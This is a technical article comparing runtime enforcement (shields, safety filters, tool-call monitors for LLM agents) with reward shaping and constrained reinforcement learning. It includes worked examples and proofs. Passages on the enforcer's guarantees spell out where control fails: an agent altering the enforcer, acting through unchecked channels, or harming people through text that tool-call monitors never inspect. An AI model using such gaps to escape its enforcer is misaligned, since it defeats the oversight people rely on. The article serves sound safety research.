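# Runtime enforcement compared with reward shaping and constrained reinforcement learning: guarantees, limits and cost to performance

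## Background: agents, safety properties and three ways to impose them

Runtime enforcement keeps a learned agent within stated rules while it acts. A separate component, the runtime enforcer, checks each action the agent proposes before it takes effect, then allows, blocks or replaces it. The agent can be a drone controller, a game-playing program or a language model that rebooks flights. Two other methods have the same aim but change the agent itself during training. Reward shaping changes the score the agent learns from, here by adding penalties for unsafe behaviour. Constrained reinforcement learning leaves the score unchanged and trains the agent under a limit on a second quantity, such as the expected number of accidents.

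Enforcers were in use well before anyone applied them to machine learning. Operating-system kernels and firewalls have long stopped programs that were about to do something forbidden. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out limits on the rules that such mechanisms can enforce. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their enforcer, the shield, is computed in advance from a formal rule and a model of the environment. More recently, researchers have also turned to language models that use software tools. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) found 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for such agents.

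### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The standard textbook account is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), chiefly the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a single number as a reward and is in a new state. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for picking an action in each state. The policy can be a table or a large neural network, and its choices may be partly random.

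A Markov decision process describes this loop mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. This requirement matters for safety rules. For example, Alshiekh and colleagues describe a rule that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. The current state is enough to judge a proposed "close" command only if it records how long the valve has been open.

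In a textbook example, a robot collects empty cans in an office, and its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the charge stays low with probability β. With probability 1 − β the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

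The agent learns to maximise the expected return. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The expected return is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. Disasters get no special treatment in this average, so a policy that occasionally strands the robot can score higher than one that never does, if it collects enough cans the rest of the time.

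Training does not keep the agent safe either. The agent finds out what an action does by trying it, and some of what it tries will be harmful. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, states that reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantee during learning or in deployment, and that penalising unsafe actions does not create one.

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors and the calculation of its reward. By this rule, a runtime enforcer is also part of the environment, even if it is mounted on the robot. From the policy's perspective, blocking an action only changes the effect of that action.

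### A courier with two routes

A hypothetical courier robot carries one parcel per trip and chooses between two routes. The short route gives a reward of 10 if the parcel arrives, but has a 5% chance of a crash, which gives 0, so its average reward is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5. The long route gives a reward of 6 and never ends in a crash.

| Route | Reward on delivery | Chance of a crash | Reward after a crash | Average reward |
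|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 5% | 0 | 9.5 |
| Long | 6 | 0% | – | 6 |

This is a very small Markov decision process, with a starting state (the depot), two actions, and two final states, "delivered" and "crashed". Each trip involves a single choice, so discounting has no effect and a policy is just the probability of taking the short route. The reward counts a crash only as a lost fee, and leaves out damage to the robot and harm to anyone in its way.

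### Traces, safety and liveness

A trace is an ordered record of what happened in a run. For the courier, one possible trace is "depot, short route, crashed". Schneider points out that the theory is the same whether the entries are states, actions or pairs of the two, but what the trace records matters a great deal when checking a rule. For example, an airline may want its booking agent to cancel a reservation only after a check on that same reservation has confirmed that the passenger has not yet flown. A list of tool names ("check, cancel") doesn't show whether the agent obeyed, since the check may have concerned another booking or come back negative. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as an example, and therefore has the trace record each tool with its arguments and result. The central finding of *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) is that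 the value of such checking depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

A specification states precisely which behaviour is permitted and which is forbidden. Specifications over traces come in two basic kinds, and the field still uses the definitions given in *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985).

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the courier never crashes. Formally, if an infinite trace σ violates a safety property P, then σ has a finite prefix σᵢ that no continuation β can extend into a trace satisfying P. In symbols, σ ∉ P implies that there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β. Once the courier has crashed, nothing it does later can undo the violation. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this rule as □¬COLLIDE, which means "at every step, no collision"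 in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences in time.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "the courier eventually delivers the parcel". Here the definition runs the other way. Every finite stretch α has at least one continuation β such that αβ ∈ P. A courier that has circled the block for a week may still deliver tomorrow, so no finite record can show that it has broken the rule. (The definition allows any continuation one can write down, including physically impossible ones. With a model of the world in hand, in which a crashed robot stays crashed, one can sometimes tell early that delivery is out of reach.)

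Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The courier delivers within 30 minutes" is a safety property because any violation is certain by minute 31. Schneider makes the same point about access to a shared computer resource, where "no user waits forever" is not a safety property but "no user waits longer than a fixed maximum" is. This matters for enforcement because a monitor that observes only the steps so far must reject a bad run at some definite moment, and no finite sequence of steps can show that a liveness property has been violated.

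Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "deliver the parcel without crashing" combines "never crash" with "eventually deliver". A method that handles only the safety property may leave the task undone, since a courier that never leaves the depot satisfies "never crash". Schneider observed more generally that forbidding more behaviour can never break a safety property, and that forbidding everything satisfies it. A record of zero violations therefore means little unless one also knows how many tasks the agent finished.

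Some sensible requirements apply to the whole distribution of traces that a policy produces, not to individual traces. One example is "the courier crashes on fewer than 1% of its trips", which no single trip can satisfy or violate. This distinction matters throughout the comparison between enforcement and training.

### Where a safety requirement can enter

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts the research by whether it shapes the reward, adds a second cost function, or blocks actions at runtime. Each method acts at a different point in the reinforcement learning loop.

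A designer can impose safety through the reward by giving the crash a negative value, like the can-collecting robot's −3 for a flat battery. Safety then becomes one more term in the sum that the agent maximises, and the agent can give up some safety for more of the other rewards, at a rate set by their relative sizes.

The designer can also impose the requirement as a limit on training. The courier's rewards stay at 10, 0 and 6, and the designer separately sets how much crashing is tolerable. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, which Wachi, Shen and Sui describe in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* as an ordinary Markov decision process with a constraint attached. Training looks for the highest expected reward among only those policies that meet the limit. The survey reviews seven common ways of writing the limit, which differ greatly. One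 of the most popular requires the average cost over an episode to stay below a threshold, while the strictest requires the cost to stay below its threshold at every step with probability one.

The remaining place to impose a safety property is between the policy and the world. The rewards and training objective can stay the same, and a runtime enforcer blocks the short route whenever the policy proposes it. Refusing or replacing a proposed action is called an override. Alshiekh and colleagues describe an enforcer that acts either before the agent chooses, by supplying a list of permitted actions, or afterward, by correcting the chosen action if necessary.

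The three methods differ in when they take effect and what information they need. A penalty or a cost limit shapes the policy during training, so safety after release depends on what the policy learned. An enforcer acts on each action, during training and afterwards, for as long as it is switched on. A penalty requires a way to detect the bad event and a number for how bad it is. A cost limit requires a measured cost and a threshold. An enforcer requires a specification and, if it is to act before trouble becomes unavoidable, an environment model, which describes how actions change the world. A designer can combine these methods, and the survey article mentions shields that also feed penalties into the reward.

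### Language agents that call tools

A language model that uses tools can be described in the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) redraws the textbook loop with the language model as the policy, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal details. The process is partially observable because the model sees user messages and tool results but not the full contents of the databases behind them. The model's actions are either ordinary text or structured actions such as tool calls, which fetch information or change something outside the model. The model receives reward for completing the task, and sometimes smaller amounts for progress along the way.

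All three ways of imposing a safety property can also be applied to language-model agents. A trainer can subtract reward when the airline agent cancels without checking. In some set-ups this penalty is imprecise. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), for instance, uses only one final reward per run, so any penalty for a bad call midway would have to be combined with the credit for finishing the job in a single number. As an example of constrained training, Wachi and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for fine-tuning language models on human judgements that balances helpfulness against harmfulness.

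Tool use makes it easier to intercept an agent's actions, because a tool call is a discrete, structured request that software can hold back before running it. Typical rules, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, refuse payments above a set amount, restrict the agent to a list of tools suited to the task, or require a check with the user before anything is deleted. The monitor that He and colleagues built also takes earlier steps into account. It adds the proposed call to the trace so far and blocks the call if the extended trace would break any rule.

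Rules about what must come next are harder. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that must email every attendee directly after changing an event. Because of the word "directly", a monitor can catch the assistant as soon as it proposes any other call. Without that word, the rule would be a liveness property, and the assistant could put off the emails indefinitely without any single call breaking the rule.

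This arrangement does not cover text. Zhang and colleagues class text as output that does not directly alter the outside world. That is true of databases, but text may directly affect the people who read it. If the airline agent wrongly assures a passenger that a refund is on its way, it makes no tool call, so a monitor on tool calls has nothing to check.

### Four questions for every method

The methods are hard to compare on a single scale because a lower crash rate, a proof and a better-trained policy are different kinds of result. Four questions make the comparison easier. Does the method rule out crashes entirely, keep them few on average, or only tend to reduce them? What assumptions does this depend on, such as that training has converged or that the map of the streets is right? How much reward does the method give up, how many tasks does it leave unfinished, and how much training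 time and computation does it need? What happens when its inputs are wrong, for example if the short route's true crash rate is 20% or the long route has a hazard missing from the map?

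## How a runtime enforcer decides which actions to stop

An enforcer that blocks an action only when it is about to cause a crash often acts too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The designer therefore has to find the safe set, which contains every state from which the agent can still avoid all forbidden states, whatever the environment does. Finding this set takes most of the effort. The enforcer then allows an action if every state it could lead to is in the safe set, and overrides it otherwise.

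### Shield synthesis on a small grid

A hypothetical warehouse robot drives on a floor of twelve cells, with an open stairwell in one corner.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | dry | wet | wet | stairwell |
| **B** | dry | dry | wet | dry |
| **C** | dry | dry | dry | dry |

At each step the robot moves one cell north (up the table), south, east or west, and it cannot leave the floor. On a dry cell it goes where the policy sends it. On a wet cell it may instead skid one cell to the east. The specification is that the robot never enters A4.

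To compute a shield, a program first translates the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the trace step by step and enters an error state as soon as the trace breaks the rule. The program then combines the automaton with the environment model, so that each state of the combined model pairs a state of the environment with a state of the automaton. The stairwell rule needs no memory, so here the combined model has only the twelve cells. A rule against spending more than two steps in a row on wet floor would need a counter, so each wet cell would appear once for each value of the count.

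The program treats the combined model as a game. The robot picks a direction, and the environment picks one of the possible results. How likely a skid is plays no role, only whether it can happen. The procedure, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes for a delivery drone in the wind, works backwards from the forbidden cell:

1. The program marks A4 as unsafe.
2. It looks for cells where every direction could lead to a marked cell. A3 is one, because the robot may skid into the stairwell whichever way it tries to go, so the program marks A3 as dangerous. B4 also borders the stairwell, but it is dry, and the robot can leave it safely to the south or west.
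3. It searches again with A3 marked and finds A2, where any move could end in a skid into A3.
4. It searches once more and finds nothing new, since A1, B2 and B3 each have a direction that cannot lead to a marked cell. The search stops.

The nine unmarked cells are the safe set. The robot has 26 possible moves from these cells, and the shield allows 22 of them. The four it blocks are east from A1 and north from B2, B3 and B4. It blocks the move from A1 to A2, even though A2 is two cells from the stairwell, because two skids in a row could take the robot from A2 to the stairwell whichever directions it chose.

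In symbols, if W is the safe set, the shield allows these actions in state s:

allowed(s) = {a : every possible successor of s under a is in W}

Every state in W has at least one such action, since otherwise the program would have marked that state. A robot that starts in W therefore never runs out of permitted moves. If the starting state lies outside W, no shield exists for that specification, and the designer has to weaken the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield blocks only actions after which some environment that fits the model would have a non-zero chance of breaking the rule, whatever the agent did next.

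Their worked example does need memory. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second, and sometimes none flows out. Combining these rules with the model of the tank gives a game with 602 states. The resulting shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve can add 6 litres before the controller may close it again, so this limit follows from the model without being written into the specification.

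### Masking, replacement and projection

An enforcer can apply its list of permitted actions before or after the policy chooses an action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) places masking in the first group, and replacement and projection in the second.

Masking would remove north from the warehouse robot's options in cell B2, and its policy would choose among south, east and west. The policy still selects the action, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of permitted actions.

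With replacement, the policy chooses freely and the enforcer swaps a forbidden action for a permitted one. This works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training. The designer has to specify which action to substitute. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) leaves this to the user and suggests a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the permitted action with the highest expected return by the agent's own estimates. Alshiekh and colleagues instead let the agent submit a ranking of actions. The enforcer carries out the highest-ranked action it permits, and chooses an action itself only if it permits none of them.

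Projection replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. If a policy outputs a steering angle of 12 degrees and only angles up to 8 degrees are safe, the vehicle steers at 8. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which is natural for angles and forces but not for a choice between north and south. The choice among masking, replacement and projection affects what the agent learns, as a later section describes.

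### Backup controllers and minimal corrections

Robots and vehicles usually have continuous states and actions, so a program cannot check them one by one. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes two filters for such systems. Both start from the admissible set, which contains every state that currently satisfies all the constraints. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the system can keep satisfying them. A car heading at full speed towards a wall one metre away is in the admissible set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot brake in time.

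The simplex filter passes the policy's control signal through unless the system is about to leave the safe set, and then switches to a backup controller:

u_act = u_policy, if the predicted state under u_policy is in the safe set
u_act = u_backup, otherwise

Here u_act is the signal that reaches the machine. The backup controller is simple and usually worse at the task, but the designer trusts it to keep the system safe.

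The active set-invariance filter looks for the smallest correction:

u_act = the u that minimises ‖u_policy − u‖, subject to BCᵢ(s, u) ≥ 0 for every constraint i

Each function BCᵢ is a barrier constraint, which rules out control signals that would carry the system across the boundary of the safe set. This filter is a form of projection.

Suppose a robot with a speed limit of 10 metres per second is travelling at 9, and the policy's next action would increase its speed by 3. A simplex filter with a backup controller that brakes by 2 reduces the speed to 7. The active set-invariance filter limits the increase to 1, so the robot travels at exactly 10. This correction is smaller, but it leaves the robot on the edge of the safe set, with no margin if the model is slightly wrong.

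Either filter needs a way to tell whether a state is safe. In an explicit approach, the designer defines the safe set in advance as a list of inequalities, which the filter can check quickly. In an implicit approach, the filter simulates the backup controller from the state in question and checks that the whole predicted path stays admissible. Hamilton and colleagues note that the simulation can require a lot of computation, and that an explicit safe set is hard to define without making it too small.

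In their survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out that maximally permissive enforcement is undecidable in general for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete jumps. This means no algorithm can work out, for every such system, exactly which actions are safe to allow. Designers therefore restrict themselves to simpler dynamics or accept an enforcer that blocks more actions than necessary. One method in the survey uses only affine barrier functions (those whose formula is linear plus a constant), which are easy to compute but overly conservative.

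### Permitting a small risk

Treating the environment as an opponent breaks down when a bad outcome is always possible but rare. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of sensors and actuators. Leaving their failures out of the model is too optimistic, while assuming that they always fail leaves the agent with nothing useful to do. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if its risk over the next h steps is at most a threshold ε. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

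risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · p_min(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over all next states s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of landing in s′. p_min(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability any policy could achieve of reaching an unsafe state from s′ in the remaining h − 1 steps. The formula therefore measures the risk of taking action a now and being as careful as possible afterwards. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield falls back on the least risky one.

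Suppose the warehouse robot skids on 10% of its moves from wet cells. In A3 the best it can do is head south, with a 10% chance of falling down the stairwell. In A2 it can head west or south, and it falls only if it skids into A3 and then skids again, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With a horizon of three steps or more, the four moves that the absolute shield blocked have these risks:

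| Move | Risk | Shield with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| East from A1 | 0.01 | allows |
| North from B2 | 0.01 | allows |
| North from B3 | 0.09 | blocks |
| North from B4 | 1 | blocks |

The robot may now drive through A2. If it skids into A3, no direction has a risk of 0.05 or less, and the fallback allows only south.

The horizon matters as much as the threshold. It usually has to be finite, because even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain over unlimited time, so a shield with an infinite horizon would block nearly every action. But a short horizon misses dangers that take longer to develop. With h = 2, the move from A1 to A2 would have a risk of zero, because the robot needs three steps to get from A1 to the stairwell. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in Pac-Man with a horizon of ten steps.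 In a small maze with one ghost, the shielded agent won 84% of its training games. In larger mazes, the shield usually could not stop the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man before it finished, and the agent won 7% of games with three ghosts and 0% with four.

Jansen and colleagues used a relative threshold. Their shield allows action a if δ · risk(s, a) is no larger than the lowest risk of any action in that state, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest alternative. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a move. Unlike a fixed threshold, this rule is strict where a riskless action exists and more lenient where every action is risky. In A1 on the warehouse floor, the robot can go south at no risk, so the shield blocks east for any δ above zero. In A3, where the lowest risk is 0.1, a shield with δ = 0.5 also allows west,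 which has a risk of 0.109.

### Safe steps, unsafe total

A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a thought experiment. An agent acts for four steps, and its overall probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.1. Action A is harmless. Action B is risky, but any policy that takes it at most once stays within the limit. Should the shield allow B in the second state?

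The shield could allow B because the agent can still meet the limit by taking A from then on, allow B only if the agent has not already taken it, or always refuse B. Always refusing works in this example, but in other models it can leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist. Keeping track of past risks tends to make the shield conservative and hard to compute, and it penalises the agent for dangers it has already escaped. The article's shield therefore allows B whenever the limit is still achievable from the current state. The article acknowledges that, because the same reasoning applies at every step, the shield allows B every time, and an agent that always takes B breaks the limit. If each B carried a 10% risk, the total risk over four steps would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

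The warehouse robot has the same problem. Each trip into A2 and back carries a 1% risk of falling down the stairwell, well below the threshold of 0.05, but over twenty trips the risk rises to about 18%.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that for every safety limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small model in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose, for example, that a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless door and a fatal one, and that the overall probability of death must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but under a policy that takes it in both, the agent is certain to die. When the agent reaches for the fatal door in the left room, whether the shield should block it depends on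 what the agent would have done in the right room, which nothing in this run reveals. Blocking the fatal door in either room interferes with a policy that meets the limit, while allowing it in both lets through the policy that does not. At a limit of exactly 0, the absolute shield enforces the limit without interfering with any acceptable policy.

Heck and colleagues then looked at two kinds of shield that are still possible. The optimistic shield adds up how much riskier each choice so far was than the safest one, weighted by the probability of reaching that point, and steps in once the sum exceeds the budget. It never overrides a policy that meets the limit, but in the two rooms it allows both fatal doors, because each adds exactly 0.5 to the sum. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst possible behaviour on every path the agent did not take. It enforces the limit, but in the experiments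 it permitted only what an absolute shield permits.

A more useful compromise builds the list of permitted choices gradually, from logs or earlier runs. The program starts with only the safest choices and adds another only after checking that even the worst policy the longer list allows would stay within the limit. In the two rooms, it permits whichever fatal door comes up first and blocks the other. These shields enforce the limit and were much more permissive in the experiments than the other safe designs, but the lists can become very long.

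### The enforcer's answer to the courier problem

The courier from the previous section makes one choice per trip, so its risks are easy to see. The short route has a risk of 0.05 and the long route a risk of 0. An absolute shield blocks the short route because a crash is possible. A probabilistic shield blocks or allows it, depending on its threshold. If the shield allows it, a policy that maximises reward takes the short route on every trip.

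| Shield | Permitted routes | Average reward | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, or ε below 0.05 | Long | 6 | 0% |
| ε of 0.05 or more | Short and long | 9.5 | 5% |

Lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.049 reduces the courier's reward by 3.5 per trip, more than a third, and cuts the crash rate from 5% to zero. No fixed threshold gives a result in between, so a designer who would accept crashes on 2% of trips cannot get that rate by adjusting ε. The threshold also applies to each trip separately, and over 100 trips on the short route, the courier has a 99.4% chance of crashing at least once. A relative threshold does not help either, because the long route has no risk and the shield blocks the short one for any δ above zero.

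This jump happens partly because the courier has only two routes. With more options, different thresholds can lead to different compromises. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivers a package among buildings, and in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of blowing it off course. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest path. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05 over 20 steps, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With ε = 0, it went all the way around them and got a lower final reward.

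The other reason is that an ordinary shield evaluates one proposed action at a time. The shields that Heck and colleagues define can also consider the probability the policy gives each action. With a total limit of 0.02, such a shield would not intervene as long as the courier took the short route on at most 40% of trips, since 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The average reward would then be 0.4 × 9.5 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.4. This requires a policy that randomises, and the shield must have access to its probabilities. If the policy chose the short route on more than 40% of trips, the shield would send the courier down the long route every time.

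### What it costs to compute a shield

Marking the dangerous states takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, and the probabilistic version takes time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps in the horizon. This time is negligible on small problems. Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for robots in 2 seconds on a 9 × 9 grid and in 0.6 seconds on a 15 × 9 grid.

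The difficulty is that models grow very quickly. One robot on the warehouse floor can be in 12 positions, two robots can be in 144 combinations of positions, and five can be in almost 250,000. If the specification depends on past events, the model must also track those events, which multiplies the number again.

The main remedy is to leave out everything that has no bearing on safety. In Pac-Man, the score depends on which dots the player has already eaten, and each dot doubles the number of states. The dots make no difference to whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. By dropping them, Jansen and colleagues reduced a model of roughly 10⁵⁰ states to one of about 10¹². They then split the work into many small calculations, handled each ghost separately, and ignored ghosts too far away to arrive within ten steps. Even so, the time on a single processor rose steeply:

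| Maze | Ghosts | Model-checking runs | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 |

The largest case took about five and a half hours. The calculations are independent, so several processors can share them. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) takes a similar approach for agents that cannot observe the full state. It splits the model into connected parts and computes their shields in parallel.

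People also have to build the model. Pranger and Könighofer's software library, TempestPy, reduces the rest of the job to a few lines of code. In their example, the user supplies a model file, asks for the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and sets the threshold to 0.05. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. The user still has to write the model in a specialised language, except for a set of grid worlds that the library translates automatically. The user also has to supply a function that maps the agent's observations to states of the model. The library represents every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces.

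Online shielding avoids computing the whole table. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) observe that many agents make real decisions only occasionally. For example, a robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next junction. While the robot is on its way, the program works out which situations it could find there, given how other agents might move in the meantime, and computes the risk of each option. The program examines only states the robot could soon reach, so the environment can be large or change over time.

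The researchers tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake. Every calculation took less than a second when looking up to 17 steps ahead. At 20 steps the slowest took about 3 seconds, and the time grew exponentially with the horizon, so that near 30 steps the slowest took minutes. They cite Jansen and colleagues, who needed roughly six hours to compute a complete shield in advance for a similar game, with a horizon of only ten steps. Online shielding avoids this long computation, but it cannot guarantee that each calculation will finish before the agent reaches its next decision. It is therefore suitable only where the agent can safely wait, such as a warehouse robot that can stop at a junction for a few seconds, and not for a fast-moving aircraft.

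## What the guarantee covers and why it does not depend on the policy

A shield guarantees that no policy can produce a forbidden trace, provided that the agent starts in the safe set and three other conditions hold. The environment model must include everything that can happen after each action, the specification must forbid everything the designer wants to prevent, and every action must pass through the enforcer.

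### A proof that leaves out the policy

Alshiekh and colleagues' proof for their shield is essentially a short induction. Let W be the safe set and sₜ the state after t steps.

1. The agent starts in W.
2. Suppose the agent is in W after t steps. The enforcer lets through only actions in allowed(sₜ), and this list contains at least one action.
3. By the definition of allowed(sₜ), every result that the model gives for the chosen action lies in W. The real result is one of these, because the model leaves nothing out. So sₜ₊₁ is in W too.
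4. The agent therefore stays in W at every step, and W contains no forbidden state.

The policy affects only which permitted action the agent takes, and step 3 holds for all of them.

Suppose the warehouse robot's policy always heads for the stairwell. It can drive the robot to B4, next to the stairwell, and propose north every time. The shield sends the robot south or west each time, so the robot never falls. There are 10,368 policies that assign one fixed direction to each of the nine safe cells. A tester would have to try them one by one, whereas the proof covers them all at once, along with policies that choose at random, depend on earlier steps or change from one step to the next.

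The guarantee therefore holds from the first step of training, when the agent acts almost at random, and does not depend on how quickly the agent learns. The designer can retrain the policy or replace the whole network without losing the guarantee or recomputing the shield, but has to recompute it if the rule or the building changes. Further training can, however, erode safety that the policy itself has learned.

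The guarantee assumes that the agent cannot alter the enforcer and cannot act through a channel the enforcer does not check. Schneider lists both requirements for execution monitors in general and calls them "isolation" and "complete mediation".

The guarantee can hold even if the model includes events that never happen or gets probabilities wrong, since an absolute shield doesn't use the probabilities. But the proof fails if the robot can also skid north, because the model leaves this out. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, once the environment does something that the model rules out, the game counts as won and the shield permits every action from then on.

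### Shields that allow some risk

This independence is weaker for shields that permit a small risk. If the courier's shield allows the short route, the crash rate can be anything from 0% to 5%, depending on how often the policy takes that route. The shield guarantees only that the rate won't exceed 5%. Over many steps, a limit on the risk of each action may not usefully limit the total risk, as the previous section showed.

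Heck and colleagues treat a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's proposed choice, and returns the choice that takes effect. A shield is strongly safe, and its guarantee independent of the policy, if it turns every policy into one that meets the overall limit. Their shields that build up a list of permitted choices from earlier runs are strongly safe.

However, the list must not change during a run. Heck and colleagues proved that a shield that updates its list at every step can let unsafe policies through, even if each list is safe by itself. In the example with two rooms and a limit of 0.5, suppose the list starts with no fatal doors. If the coin toss sends the agent to the left room and it tries to take the fatal door, the shield immediately adds that door to the list, since a policy that takes only this fatal door meets the limit. If the coin toss sends the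 agent to the right room, the shield adds the fatal door there for the same reason. The shield therefore never blocks a policy that takes the fatal door in both rooms, and the agent is certain to die. To avoid this, Heck and colleagues' shield updates the list only between runs.

### Soundness and transparency

A perfect enforcer must be both sound and transparent, as Ligatti, Bauer and Walker define those terms in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). An enforcer is sound if everything that takes effect obeys the specification, so a miss violates soundness. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeys the specification, so a false block violates transparency.

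Soundness and transparency are each easy to achieve alone. An enforcer that blocks every action is sound for any rule that an idle agent satisfies, and one that blocks nothing is transparent. Enforcement theory studies which rules allow an enforcer to be both.

These definitions work best when the trace contains only the agent's own actions, because the enforcer can then determine whether the next action would break the rule. Transparency is harder to define when chance affects the outcome. If the warehouse robot drives from A1 to A2 and returns without skidding, it has broken no rule. The shield would still have blocked the move to A2, because nobody can know in advance whether the robot will skid. To allow every run that ends safely, an enforcer would also have to allow some runs in which the robot ends up in the stairwell.

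Heck and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to policies instead of individual runs. A policy that drives into A2 does not meet a safety limit of zero, so the absolute shield may interfere with it and still count as transparent.

### What an execution monitor can enforce

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. These monitors can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

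- The monitor sees a single run, so the rule must be one that each run obeys or breaks by itself. This excludes "the courier crashes on fewer than 1% of its trips". It also excludes rules about information flow, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.
- The monitor cannot see the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it even if later steps might put things right, because the program could end before taking them.
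- The monitor has to reject every bad run after finitely many steps.

Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. One of Schneider's examples is the rule that, once a customer has paid, a service provider may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the provider can still take the money and do nothing without breaking it. The stronger rule that every paying customer eventually gets the service is not a safety property, so no such monitor can enforce it.

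A monitor cannot enforce every safety property either. It can enforce a maximum number of program steps but not a maximum waiting time in seconds, because the clock keeps running after the monitor stops the program. Likewise, it cannot enforce the courier's 30-minute deadline, because a courier that it has stopped will miss the deadline.

A shield can sometimes enforce such a deadline because it has an environment model and can choose an action itself. If the long route always takes 20 minutes, the shield can let the courier wait at the depot for up to 10 minutes and then remove waiting from the permitted actions. The usual calculation of the safe set produces this rule when the state includes the time elapsed.

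If two monitors can each stop a program, running them together enforces both rules. Shields cannot always be combined this way, because one may permit only braking while another permits only accelerating, which leaves the agent with no permitted action. The designer then has to compute a single shield for both rules, if one exists.

### Holding actions back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes an enforcer that can suppress actions and insert others, as well as stop the program. It can hold actions back while the program continues as if they had succeeded, then carry them all out if the whole sequence turns out to be valid. Databases use a similar method for transactions, where either every step takes effect or none does.

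The rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation is not a safety property, because a payment without a confirmation might still get one later. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding each payment back until the confirmation arrives and then carrying out both. If no confirmation arrives, the payment never happens, and the rule still holds.

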